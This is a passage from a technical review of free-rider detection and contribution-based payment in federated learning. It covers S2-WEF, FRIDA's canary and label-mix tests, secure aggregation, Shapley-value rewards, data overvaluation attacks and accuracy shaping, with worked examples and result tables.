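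To separate the two causes, he first judged each round by its own tables and then also sent every worker the same model. Three of the ten workers trained honestly for two rounds and faked every later one. Besides the known attacks, he used a camouflaged replay, which fakes a whole course of local steps so that its table looks more like an honest one. These are the F1 scores on MNIST when the workers' data was unevenly distributed:

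| Attack | Original WEF-defense | Each round judged alone | Each round alone, same model for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random update | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Global model plus noise | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Delta replay | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Delta replay plus noise | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Camouflaged replay | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The original defence did better on Adult and CIFAR-10, where it scored at least 0.90 against random updates and noisy copies when the data was evenly divided. But it never scored above 0.60 against plain delta replay on any dataset.

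Chen and colleagues' scheme penalizes a suspected worker by giving it a worse model to train on, which alters the evidence for the next judgment. Sending every worker the same model repaired most of the damage, but it also removed the penalty. A coordinator that wants reliable judgments during training has to postpone the penalty or use a different one, such as lower pay.

Delta replay still gets past both repairs because its table can look ordinary. Suppose the last two global models differ by 0.15, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 in the four weights of the example. The average difference is 0.08, so the replayer uploads $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$. This table is 1.41 away from each honest table, the same as the distance between the honest tables, and its similarity to each is 0.94, slightly higher than the honest tables' similarity to each other. The weights that change most in the global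 model also tend to change most for each worker, so a detector that looks for outliers has little to find.

### Simulating the replay

S2-WEF, short for submitted and simulated WEF, keeps the old comparison between workers and adds one with a replay that the coordinator simulates itself. In each round the coordinator does the following:

1. It takes the difference between the last two global models and fills in the table that a delta replayer would submit.
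2. It gives each worker a similarity score, which is the cosine similarity between the worker's table and the simulated one, divided by the sum of the differences between their entries.
3. It computes each worker's deviation score as before, but from the current round's tables only.
4. It rescales both scores around the median worker and tries to divide the workers into two clusters. If the clusters are poorly separated, it flags nobody.
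5. Otherwise, it treats the cluster farther from the median worker as suspicious and tests its members. A worker fails the similarity test if its score is more than 1.5 times the median, and the deviation test if its score is within 0.05 of the highest.
6. If at least half of the suspicious cluster fails the same test, it flags the whole cluster and leaves those workers' updates out of the average. Otherwise, it flags nobody.

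The division in the second step makes replays much easier to detect. In the example, the simulated table is $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$. Each honest table has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to it, and a disguised replay that uploads $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ has 0.98, a difference hardly worth acting on. But the honest tables each differ from the simulated one by 2 counts in total, and the disguised one by only 1. Dividing by these differences gives the honest workers a score of 0.47 and the replayer 0.98, well above the threshold of 0.71. An exact replay has no differences, so its score grows without limit. When Nakamura used the clusters alone to decide, the division raised F1 on Adult from 0.06 to 0.76.

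The deviation score covers fakes that don't resemble a replay, such as random updates. It is also a second check on replayers that add a lot of noise, since the noise makes their tables less like the simulated one but also less like other workers' tables.

### How well S2-WEF works

Nakamura tested ten workers on MNIST, Adult and CIFAR-10, with even and uneven data and the same five attacks. Either one or three workers cheated. In one scenario they stopped training permanently in the third round, and in the other a new random selection of workers cheated in each round. He ran each of the 120 combinations three times.

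S2-WEF matched or beat the better of two other detectors, STD-DAGMM and a version of WEF-defense that evaluates each round separately, in 112 of the 120 combinations. The largest gains came on replays. With one delta replayer on unevenly distributed Adult data, S2-WEF scored 0.98, against 0.02 for STD-DAGMM and 0.00 for WEF-defense. Scores were similar in the two scenarios, as expected from a detector that keeps no record of earlier rounds, so a worker can't make itself harder to detect by behaving well beforehand.

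The comparison somewhat favors S2-WEF, because WEF-defense still sent flagged workers a separate model. Compared with the simpler repair, which judges each round alone and sends every worker the same model, S2-WEF is little better at detecting crude fakes but much better at detecting replays. On MNIST with uneven data and three cheating workers, it raised F1 from 0.24 to 1.00 for delta replay and from 0.08 to 1.00 for the camouflaged version. On Adult with uneven data, the simpler repair did better against random updates, with an F1 of 0.99 to S2-WEF's 0.87.

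The camouflaged replay also did best on Adult, where S2-WEF's F1 fell to 0.78 with uneven data and three random cheats per round. The coordinator has little to compare because the Adult network is small. In Chen and colleagues' version, the second-to-last layer has 86 by 32 weights, or 2,752 counts per worker. With camouflaged replayers present, the final model's accuracy on uneven Adult data was at most 61.3%, against 64.0% under plain federated averaging. On the other datasets, it stayed within 0.3 percentage points of plain federated averaging.

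### False accusations

F1 is a useful measure only when some workers are cheating. A real consortium may go months without a cheater, and during that time the relevant measure is how often the coordinator accuses honest members. Nakamura measured this with ten honest workers. Clustering alone flagged 18% to 22% of them per round, depending on the dataset. Adding the tests in steps 5 and 6 cut this to 7% on MNIST and 10% on Adult and CIFAR-10.

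At a 10% false-positive rate, a run of 50 rounds with ten honest workers would produce about 50 false accusations. F1 scores can still be near 1 when a free-rider is present, because it usually forms the suspicious cluster by itself. When there is no free-rider, an honest worker with unusual data can end up in that cluster instead. The final tests don't fully protect this worker, since some worker always has the highest deviation score. If the honest worker is alone in its cluster, it automatically fails the deviation test and the coordinator flags it.

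A false accusation rate of 7% to 10% is far too high for penalties after a single verdict. Lin and Zhang's payment calculation allows about 1% at most. Waiting for repeated verdicts would help against a worker that stops training for good, but it would do little against one that fakes one round in ten. Even with perfect detection, that worker's record would look the same as that of an honest worker wrongly accused at the same rate. False accusations also probably fall repeatedly on the members with the most unusual data, and a consortium may have invited them for that data.

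### What a cheat can still do

The coordinator sees only the model a worker started from, the model the worker returned, and a table of counts that the worker filled in itself. The returned model doesn't show whether those counts are true, because a weight can move a lot in every local step and still end up where it began.

Workers that switch are well placed to exploit this because they have already produced honest tables. Such a worker could attach a genuine table from round two to a fake update in round twenty. If the same weights tend to move most throughout training, both of S2-WEF's scores would look normal. Nakamura says that detecting a worker that learns to forge tables from its honest rounds is an unsolved problem. He proposes that the coordinator pick the layer at random, so that a cheat would need convincing tables for many layers, and he argues that preparing them for a large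 model could take more computation than honest training. That seems optimistic for a worker that switches, because it does the training anyway during its honest rounds, and counting the moves in every layer takes one comparison per weight per step.

A detector that scores workers' updates avoids the problem of forged tables, but free-riders can still disguise their updates, which is why Chen and colleagues asked for tables. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) computes its scores without any information that workers report about themselves. With one free-rider among five workers, it detected the free-rider accurately in the middle and later phases of training but less well early on.

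S2-WEF also needs an honest majority, because its rescaling and its similarity threshold both depend on the median worker. Nakamura argues that a minority would struggle to stay below both thresholds without knowing the honest workers' scores. He didn't test a cheat designed to stay below them, and a worker that had trained honestly for a while could at least use its own scores as a guide. *PASS* (Mišić and Wang, 2022) reports an audit of submitted parameters that still works when cheats outnumber honest workers, with an F1 of 0.87 against selfish free-riders.

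Nakamura further assumes that all cheats use the same attack at the same time. Mixed attacks could exploit the deviation threshold, which depends on the most unusual worker. A free-rider that sends an extremely unusual table raises the threshold, which can hide others whose tables are only slightly unusual. In a consortium of known companies, nobody would volunteer to send such a table, but in a permissionless network a cheat could register a Sybil identity to do it.

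The method suits small groups best because its deviation score compares every pair of workers, which takes 45 comparisons for ten workers and 499,500 for a thousand. For larger groups, Nakamura proposes comparing each worker with a random sample of the others. All workers must also train networks whose second-to-last layers have the same shape, so the method can't be used in systems where weaker machines train smaller models. Nakamura has not yet tried S2-WEF on large language models.

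## Checking for real data without seeing it

Most of the detectors described so far look for signs of faking, so they can miss a new kind of fake. *FRIDA*, which Recasens, Horváth and colleagues first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, looks for signs of training instead. An update carries traces of the data it was computed from, and a curious coordinator could use privacy attacks to learn about, say, a hospital's patients. *FRIDA* adapts these attacks to check whether a worker trained. If an update has no traces of real data, the worker probably didn't.

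Two of the four tests use membership inference, which works out whether a particular example was in the training data. The other two use property inference, which estimates a property of the whole dataset, here its mix of labels.

### Tests with planted examples

For the membership tests, the coordinator needs its own real, labelled examples. Each round, it sends all workers the same 100 new examples, called canaries, which they train on after training on their own data.

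The loss test then has three steps:

1. The coordinator measures the error of each returned model on the canaries.
2. It computes the group's average error and standard deviation.
3. It flags every worker whose error is more than one standard deviation from the average.

Suppose seven honest workers each have an error of 0.2 and one free-rider, which ignored the canaries, has an error of 1.0. The free-rider is then 2.65 standard deviations from the average error, and each honest worker is 0.38 from it. The test needs an honest majority. If five of the eight workers are free-riders, each free-rider is 0.77 standard deviations from the average and each honest worker is 1.29, so the coordinator accuses the honest workers.

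The cosine test checks each worker without comparing it with the others. For any example, the coordinator can compute the direction in which the model would have to move to do better on it. In a large network, these directions are almost perpendicular for different examples, so an update leans slightly towards the examples used to compute it and not towards others. The coordinator compares each worker's update with the directions for the 100 canaries and for 100 similar examples that it withheld. If a t-test finds no difference between the two sets of similarities, the coordinator flags the worker.

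### Tests that read the label mix

A classifier's last layer has one output per label, and training on a label changes that output's weights in a characteristic way. The coordinator measures these changes by training on artificial examples made from noise, 20 per label. It then finds the label with the strongest effect on a worker's update, counts one example of it, subtracts its typical effect, and repeats until it has counted as many examples as the worker declared. The workers do no extra training.

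The consistency test compares this estimated mix with the one from the previous round. An honest worker's data stays the same, so its estimates vary about as much as other honest workers' do. A free-rider's estimates vary more or less than that, depending on how it fakes its updates. In the experiments, free-riders' estimates generally varied less.

In the diversity test, the coordinator tries to rebuild each worker's label mix by combining an even mix with the group's mix. An update that is mostly noise gives a roughly even mix, and a replay gives the group's mix. Suppose the group's mix over four labels is 45/35/15/5. A noisy replay might give 35/30/20/15, which is exactly halfway between the group's mix and an even one. A hospital with 10/10/70/10 can't be rebuilt this way, and the closest combination is 13/19/31/37. A small rebuilding error is suspicious, and the coordinator again flags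 workers whose error is more than one standard deviation from the average.

### How well the tests work

Recasens and colleagues tested three kinds of fake update that a free-rider can send without any data. The first is the unchanged model with added noise, and the second is delta replay with added noise. The third, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2021, rescales the group's last update to follow the trend in update size, then adds just enough noise to match the length and angle of an honest update.

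Eight workers with 4,000 images each trained AlexNet, an image classifier with 62 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. These are the F1 scores with one free-rider using Zhu and colleagues' fake:

| Test | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, very uneven data | CIFAR-100, even data | CIFAR-100, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
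| Cosine | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Diversity | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Length of the update only | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Only the diversity test works on very uneven data. It does much better with more labels, probably because an honest mix of 100 labels almost never looks like a blend of two standard mixes. The cosine test's result was 0.11, but it varied enormously between runs, and with two free-riders it was 0.73.

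The four tests from Recasens and colleagues help most against a fake update designed to have the right length. Against noisy replay on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, the best of the four scored 0.89, while checking only the length of the update scored 0.98. Recasens and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that the tests match or beat simple checks in nearly all settings.

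The cosine test has the clearest advantage in large groups. With 100 workers, evenly divided data and a smaller network, it scored between 0.90 and 0.97 against all three fakes, whether 10, 20 or 40 workers were free-riding. STD-DAGMM, the detector from 2019, scored at most 0.05 with 40 free-riders. It also took about 17 seconds per round, compared with 2 for the cosine test.

Like WEF-defense, the other three tests accuse honest workers when nobody cheats. In any group with differing scores, somebody is at least one standard deviation from the average, so the coordinator accuses someone in practically every round. If honest scores follow a bell curve, it accuses about a third of the workers. These tests can rank suspects but can't justify a penalty by themselves. The version of *FRIDA* for Flower, an open-source federated learning framework, still includes flagged workers' updates in the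 average unless the user changes a setting.

### Training on the canaries and nothing else

A free-rider with some computing power can train only on the canaries. In these experiments, three passes over 100 images took 7% of an honest worker's work. When Recasens and colleagues tried this, the cosine test no longer distinguished the free-rider from an honest worker, though the free-rider's error on the canaries still stood out. They consider the label tests immune to this attack, but they tried it only against the two canary tests.

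A free-rider without data can also save the canaries and train on them. The coordinator sends 100 new images per round, so after 40 rounds the free-rider has 4,000, as many as each honest worker, and can train properly from then on.

A worker with real data can cheat partially by training on less than it declared. If it uses only a tenth of the declared data, its update still contains genuine traces of data. The tests look for evidence that a worker trained and give little idea of how much data it used.

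### Noise that protects the honest worker's data

When an honest hospital takes the diversity test, the coordinator learns roughly what mix of diagnoses the hospital's patients have. Consortium members may refuse to allow this, and the usual protections against it also weaken the tests.

One protection is differential privacy, in which each worker limits the size of its update and adds enough random noise that no single record noticeably changes what the coordinator receives. Recasens and colleagues repeated their test with eight workers, one of them a free-rider, while the honest workers added such noise. The loss test's F1 dropped to between 0.04 and 0.23, and the cosine test's to between 0.20 and 0.25. A coordinator that accused all eight workers would score 0.22. The noise hid the honest workers' use of the canaries, so they looked like free-riders too.

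With privacy noise added, the diversity test scored at least 0.88 against two of the fakes, which supports Recasens and colleagues' description of the label tests as robust to the noise. Against noisy replay, its score fell from at least 0.78 without the noise to between 0.16 and 0.39 with it.

In 2019, Lin and colleagues found that differential privacy could help detection, but they used a different form of it, in which the coordinator added the noise after averaging and so still saw each worker's update without noise. Detection improved because workers in this form participate at random, which makes a delta replay larger than one round's update. A replayer can correct the size by dividing by the number of rounds between the models. Lin and colleagues mention this, but the replayers in their test don't seem to have done it.

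### How an idle worker disappears in a sum

Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a protocol in which random masks hide each update and cancel when the coordinator adds the masked updates together.

Suppose workers A, B and C train a model with one parameter. A's update is −0.12 and B's is −0.06. C did nothing, so its update is 0. Each pair secretly agrees on a random mask, which one worker adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The masks are 0.70 for A and B, −0.40 for A and C, and 0.25 for B and C.

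| Worker | True update | Masks | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.12 | +0.70 − 0.40 | 0.18 |
| B | −0.06 | −0.70 + 0.25 | −0.51 |
| C | 0.00 | +0.40 − 0.25 | 0.15 |
| **Sum** | −0.18 | 0.00 | −0.18 |

The coordinator gets the right sum and can't tell that C was idle. The same three messages would arrive if each worker had sent an honest update of −0.06 and the masks had been 0.70, −0.46 and 0.25. Any three updates that add up to −0.18 fit these messages equally well. In the real protocol, each pair of workers expands a short shared secret into a mask for every parameter.

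C has to take part in the masking, which takes much less work than training. If C dropped out, its masks would not cancel, and the coordinator would notice and need the other workers' help to remove the leftover masks. In newer protocols such as *DisAgg* (2026), a small committee of workers does part of the adding in place of the coordinator, which still doesn't see any single worker's update.

All the update tests described so far fail here, including the check for zeros. Recasens and colleagues suggest using two servers, one that knows the workers' names and one that sees the updates without names. The second server could discard a fake without knowing who sent it. But withholding a reward requires linking the update back to a name, and the consistency test depends on recognising the same worker from one round to the next. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this problem by letting a worker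 prove, without revealing its update, that it trained.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a protocol that reveals a position in the summed update only if enough workers sent a non-zero value there. To count them, the protocol discloses which positions are non-zero in each worker's update. As a side effect, this exposes the crudest fake, in which a worker returns the model unchanged, because that update is zero everywhere. The worker could avoid this by adding a tiny random number to each parameter.

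### What the coordinator can infer from sums

If different workers take part in each round, the coordinator can compare rounds. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, assume that the coordinator knows who took part and can measure the global model's accuracy after every round. Normally each round improves the model less than the one before. The coordinator scores departures from this pattern with three rules:

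- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its workers gain a point.
- In the same case, the previous round's workers lose a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, its workers lose a point.

Suppose C is idle again. A and B raise accuracy by 5 percentage points in round one, B and C raise it by 1 in round two, A and B raise it by 3 in round three, and A and C lower it by 1 in round four. After round three, A and B each gain a point and B and C each lose one. After round four, A and C each lose a point. C ends at −2, and A and B end at 0. A lost a point only because it was paired with C, and such unlucky pairings can even out only over many rounds.

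Pejó and colleagues ran 100 rounds on four tasks, pairing two image datasets with two networks. The free-rider sent zeros. With five workers, two per round, its average final score was between −13 and −25, while the honest workers' was between −3 and −5. With 100 workers, ten per round, the free-rider scored better than the average honest worker in two of the four tasks. Each worker took part in only about ten rounds, and one idle worker among ten changes a round's result very little.

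Pejó and colleagues regard all this as a privacy leak and point out that the simplest fix is for every worker to take part in every round. Every worker then gets the same score, so the method fails. Companies and hospitals in a consortium usually all take part in every round anyway, and this is the setting where a free-rider most wants the model.

A coordinator can recover differences between workers by summing their updates in smaller groups. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) puts workers in overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each. In its example with five workers, one group contains workers 1, 2 and 4, and the other contains 2, 3 and 5. If only the sum from workers 1, 2 and 4 looks bad, the culprit is 1 or 4. This weakens privacy, because each worker's update is now hidden in a sum of three instead of five. More groups would identify the culprit more precisely,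 but could leave fewer workers in each sum.

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combined such groups with the scoring rules and repeated the test every round. With 15 workers and one to seven attackers, F1 was between 0.80 and 0.91 on photographs of skin lesions. Repeating the test weakens privacy further, because a worker's model hardly changes between late rounds and the coordinator can combine sums from several of those rounds.

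These scores are for detecting attackers, and idle workers should be harder to find. A group of three in which one worker has mislabelled data moves in a wrong direction, whereas a group with one idle worker moves in a good direction but only two-thirds as far. A delta replayer hides even this shortfall, because it adds a plausible step of its own.

The coordinator can also ask each worker to subtract its own update from the new global model and measure how much worse the model becomes. But a worker that reports on itself can lie, so *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) bases each worker's score only on the other workers' reports. The drawback is that idle workers still get credit. In the paper's example, three workers whose true contributions are 0, 1 and 2 get scores of 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

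The problem gets worse as the group grows. If nine of ten workers contribute equally, the tenth does nothing, and contributions simply add up, the formula gives the idle worker 72/81 and each of the others 73/81. If pay were proportional to score, the idle worker would earn 98.6% as much as an honest worker. The ranking is still correct, and subtracting the lowest score from everyone's would leave the idle worker with nothing, but it would do the same to the weakest honest worker if nobody were idle. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested detection on a worker with deliberately wrong labels, not on a free-rider. The mislabeled worker usually got the lowest score.

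*PVF-FD* (2026) uses encrypted data to detect free-riders in vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop might. Each party sends a numerical summary of its records, and honest summaries differ so much that looking for outliers doesn't work well. The method gives the parties a second task that draws honest summaries closer to information held by the party with the labels. A free-rider's summaries stay farther away, and the parties can measure this distance without decrypting the summaries.

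## Overstated data and payment by contribution

The detectors described so far try to determine whether a worker trained at all. Anyone dividing payment among workers must also decide how much each one's training was worth, and a worker that did train can still lie about that.

The simplest rule pays workers in proportion to the number of examples they declare. Suppose the three hospitals from the earlier example, with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, share a fee of $100,000. The smallest can falsely declare 10,000 scans at no cost, which raises its pay from $10,000 to about $52,600 and cuts the largest one's from $60,000 to about $31,600. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, call such schemes prone to dishonest behaviour.

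Counting a worker's files wouldn't show how much real data it has, because the worker can pad its dataset with made-up records. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* that participants can fill their submissions with random values or generative model output when rewards grow with quantity.

If the coordinator instead gives every worker the same weight, as Nakamura does, and the same pay, each hospital gets $33,333 and has no reason to lie about its scans. But the largest hospital also has no reason to contribute more scans than the smallest. Equal weighting also makes the model worse, because each scan from the smallest hospital counts six times as much as a scan from the largest.

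### The Shapley value

A better rule would pay each worker for its effect on the model, but that effect depends on who else takes part. The first dataset of a given kind helps a lot and the tenth hardly at all. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, deals with this by averaging. Imagine that the workers join one at a time in a random order, and that each is credited with the improvement it brings on joining. A worker's Shapley value is its average credit over all $N!$ possible orders of the $N$ workers:

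$$s_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the score of a model trained by the group $S$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of workers that come before worker $i$ in the order $\pi$. This is the only rule under which the payments sum to the total gain, equal contributors receive equal payments, a worker that never changes the score receives nothing, and the payment for several uses of the model equals the sum of the payments for each use.

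Suppose A and B each score 60 alone and 80 together. Whoever joins first earns 60 and the other earns 20, so each averages 40 over the two possible orders.

Now a third worker, C, submits a copy of A's work. A and C together still score 60, and adding B to either or both of them gives 80. There are six orders:

| Order | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 20 | 0 |
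| B, A, C | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| **Average** | **23.3** | **33.3** | **23.3** |

The copier earns as much as the worker it copied, and B also loses money, though nobody copied B. This follows from the rule that equal contributors earn equal pay, because a model's score doesn't show who did the work first.

If C is a Sybil identity of A, A collects 46.7 instead of 40 without doing any more training. A's payment rises as it adds identities, and with nine identities A would collect 56 and B would collect 24.

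Under leave-one-out, a score that takes less compute, each worker earns the amount by which the model gets worse without that worker. In the example, A and C earn nothing because each makes the other redundant, and B earns 20. Duplicate identities therefore earn nothing, but a copier can reduce an honest worker's pay to zero.

### Scoring every round separately

The Shapley value assumes that the coordinator can score a model trained by any group of workers. In federated learning, the workers would have to retrain the model for every group. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, avoid this by scoring one round at a time:

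1. The workers chosen for the round train and submit their updates as usual.
2. The coordinator averages the updates of each possible subgroup, applies each average to the current global model, and measures the result on test data.
3. From these measurements, it computes each worker's Shapley value for the round.
4. When training ends, it adds up each worker's values over all the rounds.

The workers do no extra training or communication, but the coordinator needs test data. It also has to see each update separately, so the method doesn't work under secure aggregation.

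A worker that returns the global model unchanged scores badly. Suppose A and B submit the same good update, which would raise accuracy by 9 percentage points, and C submits all zeros. Under a plain average, C's zeros shrink the step, and if the gain shrinks in proportion, the three together raise accuracy by only 6 points. A and B then score 4.25 each and C scores −2.5. But if C uses delta replay and the previous round's step still helps as much as a new one, every subgroup gains 9 points and each worker scores 3. Scoring by results gives C the same score as A and B because the replayed step does improve the model.

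The scores also depend heavily on timing. Each round's scores add up to that round's improvement, and most of the improvement comes early. If the first round raises accuracy by 50 points and the thirtieth by 0.5, a worker who contributes the same share of the improvement in both rounds earns a hundred times as much for the first. A selfish free-rider could train while the pay is high and then fake the rest. Wang, Rausch and colleagues saw the inflated early scores in their tests and tried rescaling every round's scores to the same size. This made workers with wrong labels much easier to identify, but the scores no longer added up to the value of the model, as a consortium needs them to when dividing its profits.

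Chance also affects scores when only some workers take part in each round. When Wang, Rausch and colleagues picked 10 of 100 workers per round and divided the data unevenly, workers picked often tended to score higher, and those picked rarely were more likely to have negative scores. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) also warns that this version of the Shapley value may be unfair. Two hospitals with identical data can earn different amounts if the coordinator calls on them in different rounds.

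The experiments tested the scores on workers with wrong labels and on workers that planted hidden behaviour in the model, but not on free-riders.

### The price of a precise score

A round with 10 workers has 1,023 subgroups to test, and a round with 20 has about a million. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) treats exact computation as infeasible beyond 20 workers.

Coordinators can instead sample a limited number of random orders. Wang, Rausch and colleagues give a bound on how many they need. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, all $m$ workers' scores for a round are within $\epsilon$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

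$$\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

orders, each of which takes $m$ tests. For 100 workers, an error of at most one percentage point and 95% confidence, this comes to about 166,000 orders, or 16.6 million tests per round. For ten workers it comes to 1.2 million, far more than the 1,023 tests that give the exact answer. The bound assumes the worst case, and fewer orders would usually do, but *Rewarding the Heroes* still puts the practical cost of sampling at thousands of evaluations, too many for the time available in a round.

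Late in training, even a one-point error is too large. If a round raises accuracy by half a point, the average share of ten workers is 0.05 points. In one experiment, Wang, Rausch and colleagues computed the scores on 1,000 test images for MNIST and 800 for CIFAR-10, so a single image could change the measured accuracy by at least 0.1 points. Pay for a late round would then depend largely on luck. Permissionless networks need a method that takes less computation, and Gauntlet measures how much each update reduces the model's error.

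### Cheating during the valuation

Some consortia might instead value data after training by having members retrain the model on different parts of the data, which gives members a new opportunity to lie. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker that trains the main model honestly and cheats only while the coordinator measures its contribution.

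In their setting, each worker's dataset consists of several blocks, and the coordinator computes a Shapley value for every block. To test each combination of blocks, the workers that hold those blocks retrain the model on them. A worker knows which of its blocks are in the test and can tell from the formula whether a good or a bad result would raise its score. If its share of the blocks in the test is larger than its share of all the blocks, a good result raises its score, so it secretly trains on its whole dataset. If its share is smaller, a bad result raises its score, so it corrupts its data.

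Suppose A and B own two blocks each, and every block adds 10 points to the model's score. If both are honest, each earns 20. Then A cheats in two kinds of test:

- When the coordinator asks for a model trained on just one of A's blocks, A uses both. The model scores 20 instead of 10.
- When the coordinator asks for a model trained on both of B's blocks and one of A's, A corrupts its block so that it adds nothing. The model scores 20 instead of 30.

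A now earns 26.7 and B earns 13.3. The finished model is exactly the same as before.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three workers and 11 or 12 blocks. They did 90 runs, each with one randomly chosen attacker. The attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 139% when three regional rental companies trained a model to predict apartment rents, by 106% when three financial companies held different facts about the same customers, and by 210% when three medical institutions held different patients and mostly different tests. Based on the averages for the rental companies, the attacker's share of the total credit rose from about a third to four fifths.

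Leave-one-out scores rose by up to 53,265%, but this figure exaggerates the effect because the honest score was close to zero. The attack also misled a coordinator that used the scores to choose data. When the coordinator kept only the two rental blocks with the highest Shapley values, the model's accuracy was 83.5% after an attack, compared with 89.9% without one.

The proposed remedy, Truth-Shapley, first computes a value for each worker from tests in which every worker contributes either all of its data or none. It then divides this value among the worker's blocks. In the example, A's total depends on tests of A's whole dataset, B's whole dataset and both together, so A earns 20 and can't gain by misusing a single block. A worker can raise its total only by making the models that include it as good as possible.

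The attack could not have affected Truth-Shapley in the experiments, because the simulated attacker cheats only in tests where the formula rewards cheating, and Truth-Shapley has no such tests. The more informative result is that selecting data with Truth-Shapley worked about as well as selecting it with the ordinary Shapley value when there was no attack.

Truth-Shapley relies on each worker believing that its real dataset would produce the best model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for a worker that also wants to poison the model. The method doesn't stop copying either, because it gives each whole worker its ordinary Shapley value, so A and its second identity C would still earn 46.7. It also takes a lot of compute, since the number of retraining runs grows as $2^{N+M}$ for $N$ workers with up to $M$ blocks each. Ten workers with four blocks each would need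 on the order of 16,000 runs.

The round-by-round method isn't open to this attack. The coordinator forms the subgroups from updates workers have already submitted, so a worker can't behave differently in different tests.

### Paying with a better or worse model

In a consortium the reward is usually the model, so the coordinator can give workers models of different quality according to their contributions. The early schemes CFFL and RFFL give weak contributors a weaker model. CFFL measures contributions on a test dataset held by the coordinator. RFFL needs no such dataset and scores workers by the similarity of their updates. Nakamura cites a report that RFFL is ineffective against delta replay. Both schemes build up a record over many rounds, which makes it harder for them, as for WEF-defense, to catch a worker that stops training partway.

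*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) examines how a coordinator should set the quality of the models it gives workers so that they choose to collect more data. In this setting, nobody lies and the workers know the rules. Each worker decides how much data to collect by weighing the model's accuracy against the cost of collecting the data.

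Suppose four hospitals value accuracy equally, and a model trained on $m$ scans has an accuracy of $0.95 - 2/\sqrt{m}$. Collecting a scan costs a hospital as much as it would pay for 0.0125 percentage points of accuracy. A hospital working alone stops at 400 scans, because the next scan would add less than 0.0125 points, and its model is 85% accurate.

If the hospitals pool their data and all receive the full model, each cuts back until the total is 400 scans again. They do this because at 1,600 scans, which would give 90% accuracy, one more scan is worth only an eighth of its cost. If one hospital can collect scans more cheaply than the others, it collects all of them and the rest collect none, which Karimireddy and colleagues call catastrophic free-riding. If a problem is too expensive for any single hospital, none of them starts work on it and it remains unsolved.

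Their remedy, accuracy shaping, makes each extra scan pay for itself:

1. Up to the 400 scans it would have collected anyway, a hospital receives a model only as good as its own data would produce.
2. Beyond that, each further scan raises the accuracy of its model by slightly more than the scan costs.
3. Once the hospital's model is as good as the full one, the accuracy stops rising at this rate, and the hospital stops collecting.

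| | Scans per hospital | Total scans | Accuracy | Accuracy minus cost of scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 400 | 400 | 85.0% | 80.0 |
| Full model for everyone | 100 on average | 400 | 85.0% | 83.8 on average |
| Accuracy shaping | 939 | 3,756 | 91.7% | 80.0 |

Accuracy shaping collects more than nine times as much data, and in the end every hospital receives the full model. The coordinator only has to threaten to give out worse models. The hospitals are no better off than if they had worked alone, because the whole gain from cooperation goes into collecting more data. The model's users, such as the hospitals' patients, get the benefit.

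The scheme needs a coordinator that knows each worker's cost per example, though Karimireddy and colleagues also give a version for unknown costs, which collects less data. Above all, the coordinator needs a true count of each worker's examples. In the model, workers send it their actual data, which federated learning is meant to avoid. If a hospital could declare 939 scans and collect none without being caught, it would receive a model with 91.2% accuracy, trained on the other three hospitals' scans, at no cost. That is more than 11 points better than it would do by being honest. Karimireddy and colleagues say that where privacy keeps the data hidden, the scheme would need some way to verify that the examples aren't fake.

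### Making the truth pay

Later schemes are designed to make honest reporting the most profitable choice. They address different lies, and each assumes that something else has been verified.

*Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) deals with lies about cost by having data owners bid in an auction. The buyer divides each bid by the quality of the data and by its estimated effect on the model, then buys from the lowest result upwards until the budget runs out. Each winner receives the highest price it could have bid and still won. Its own bid doesn't set that price, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its costs. The buyer must be able to measure quality, which it does with automated checks for cleanliness, diversity, novelty and labelling. Machine-generated text could do well on several of these.

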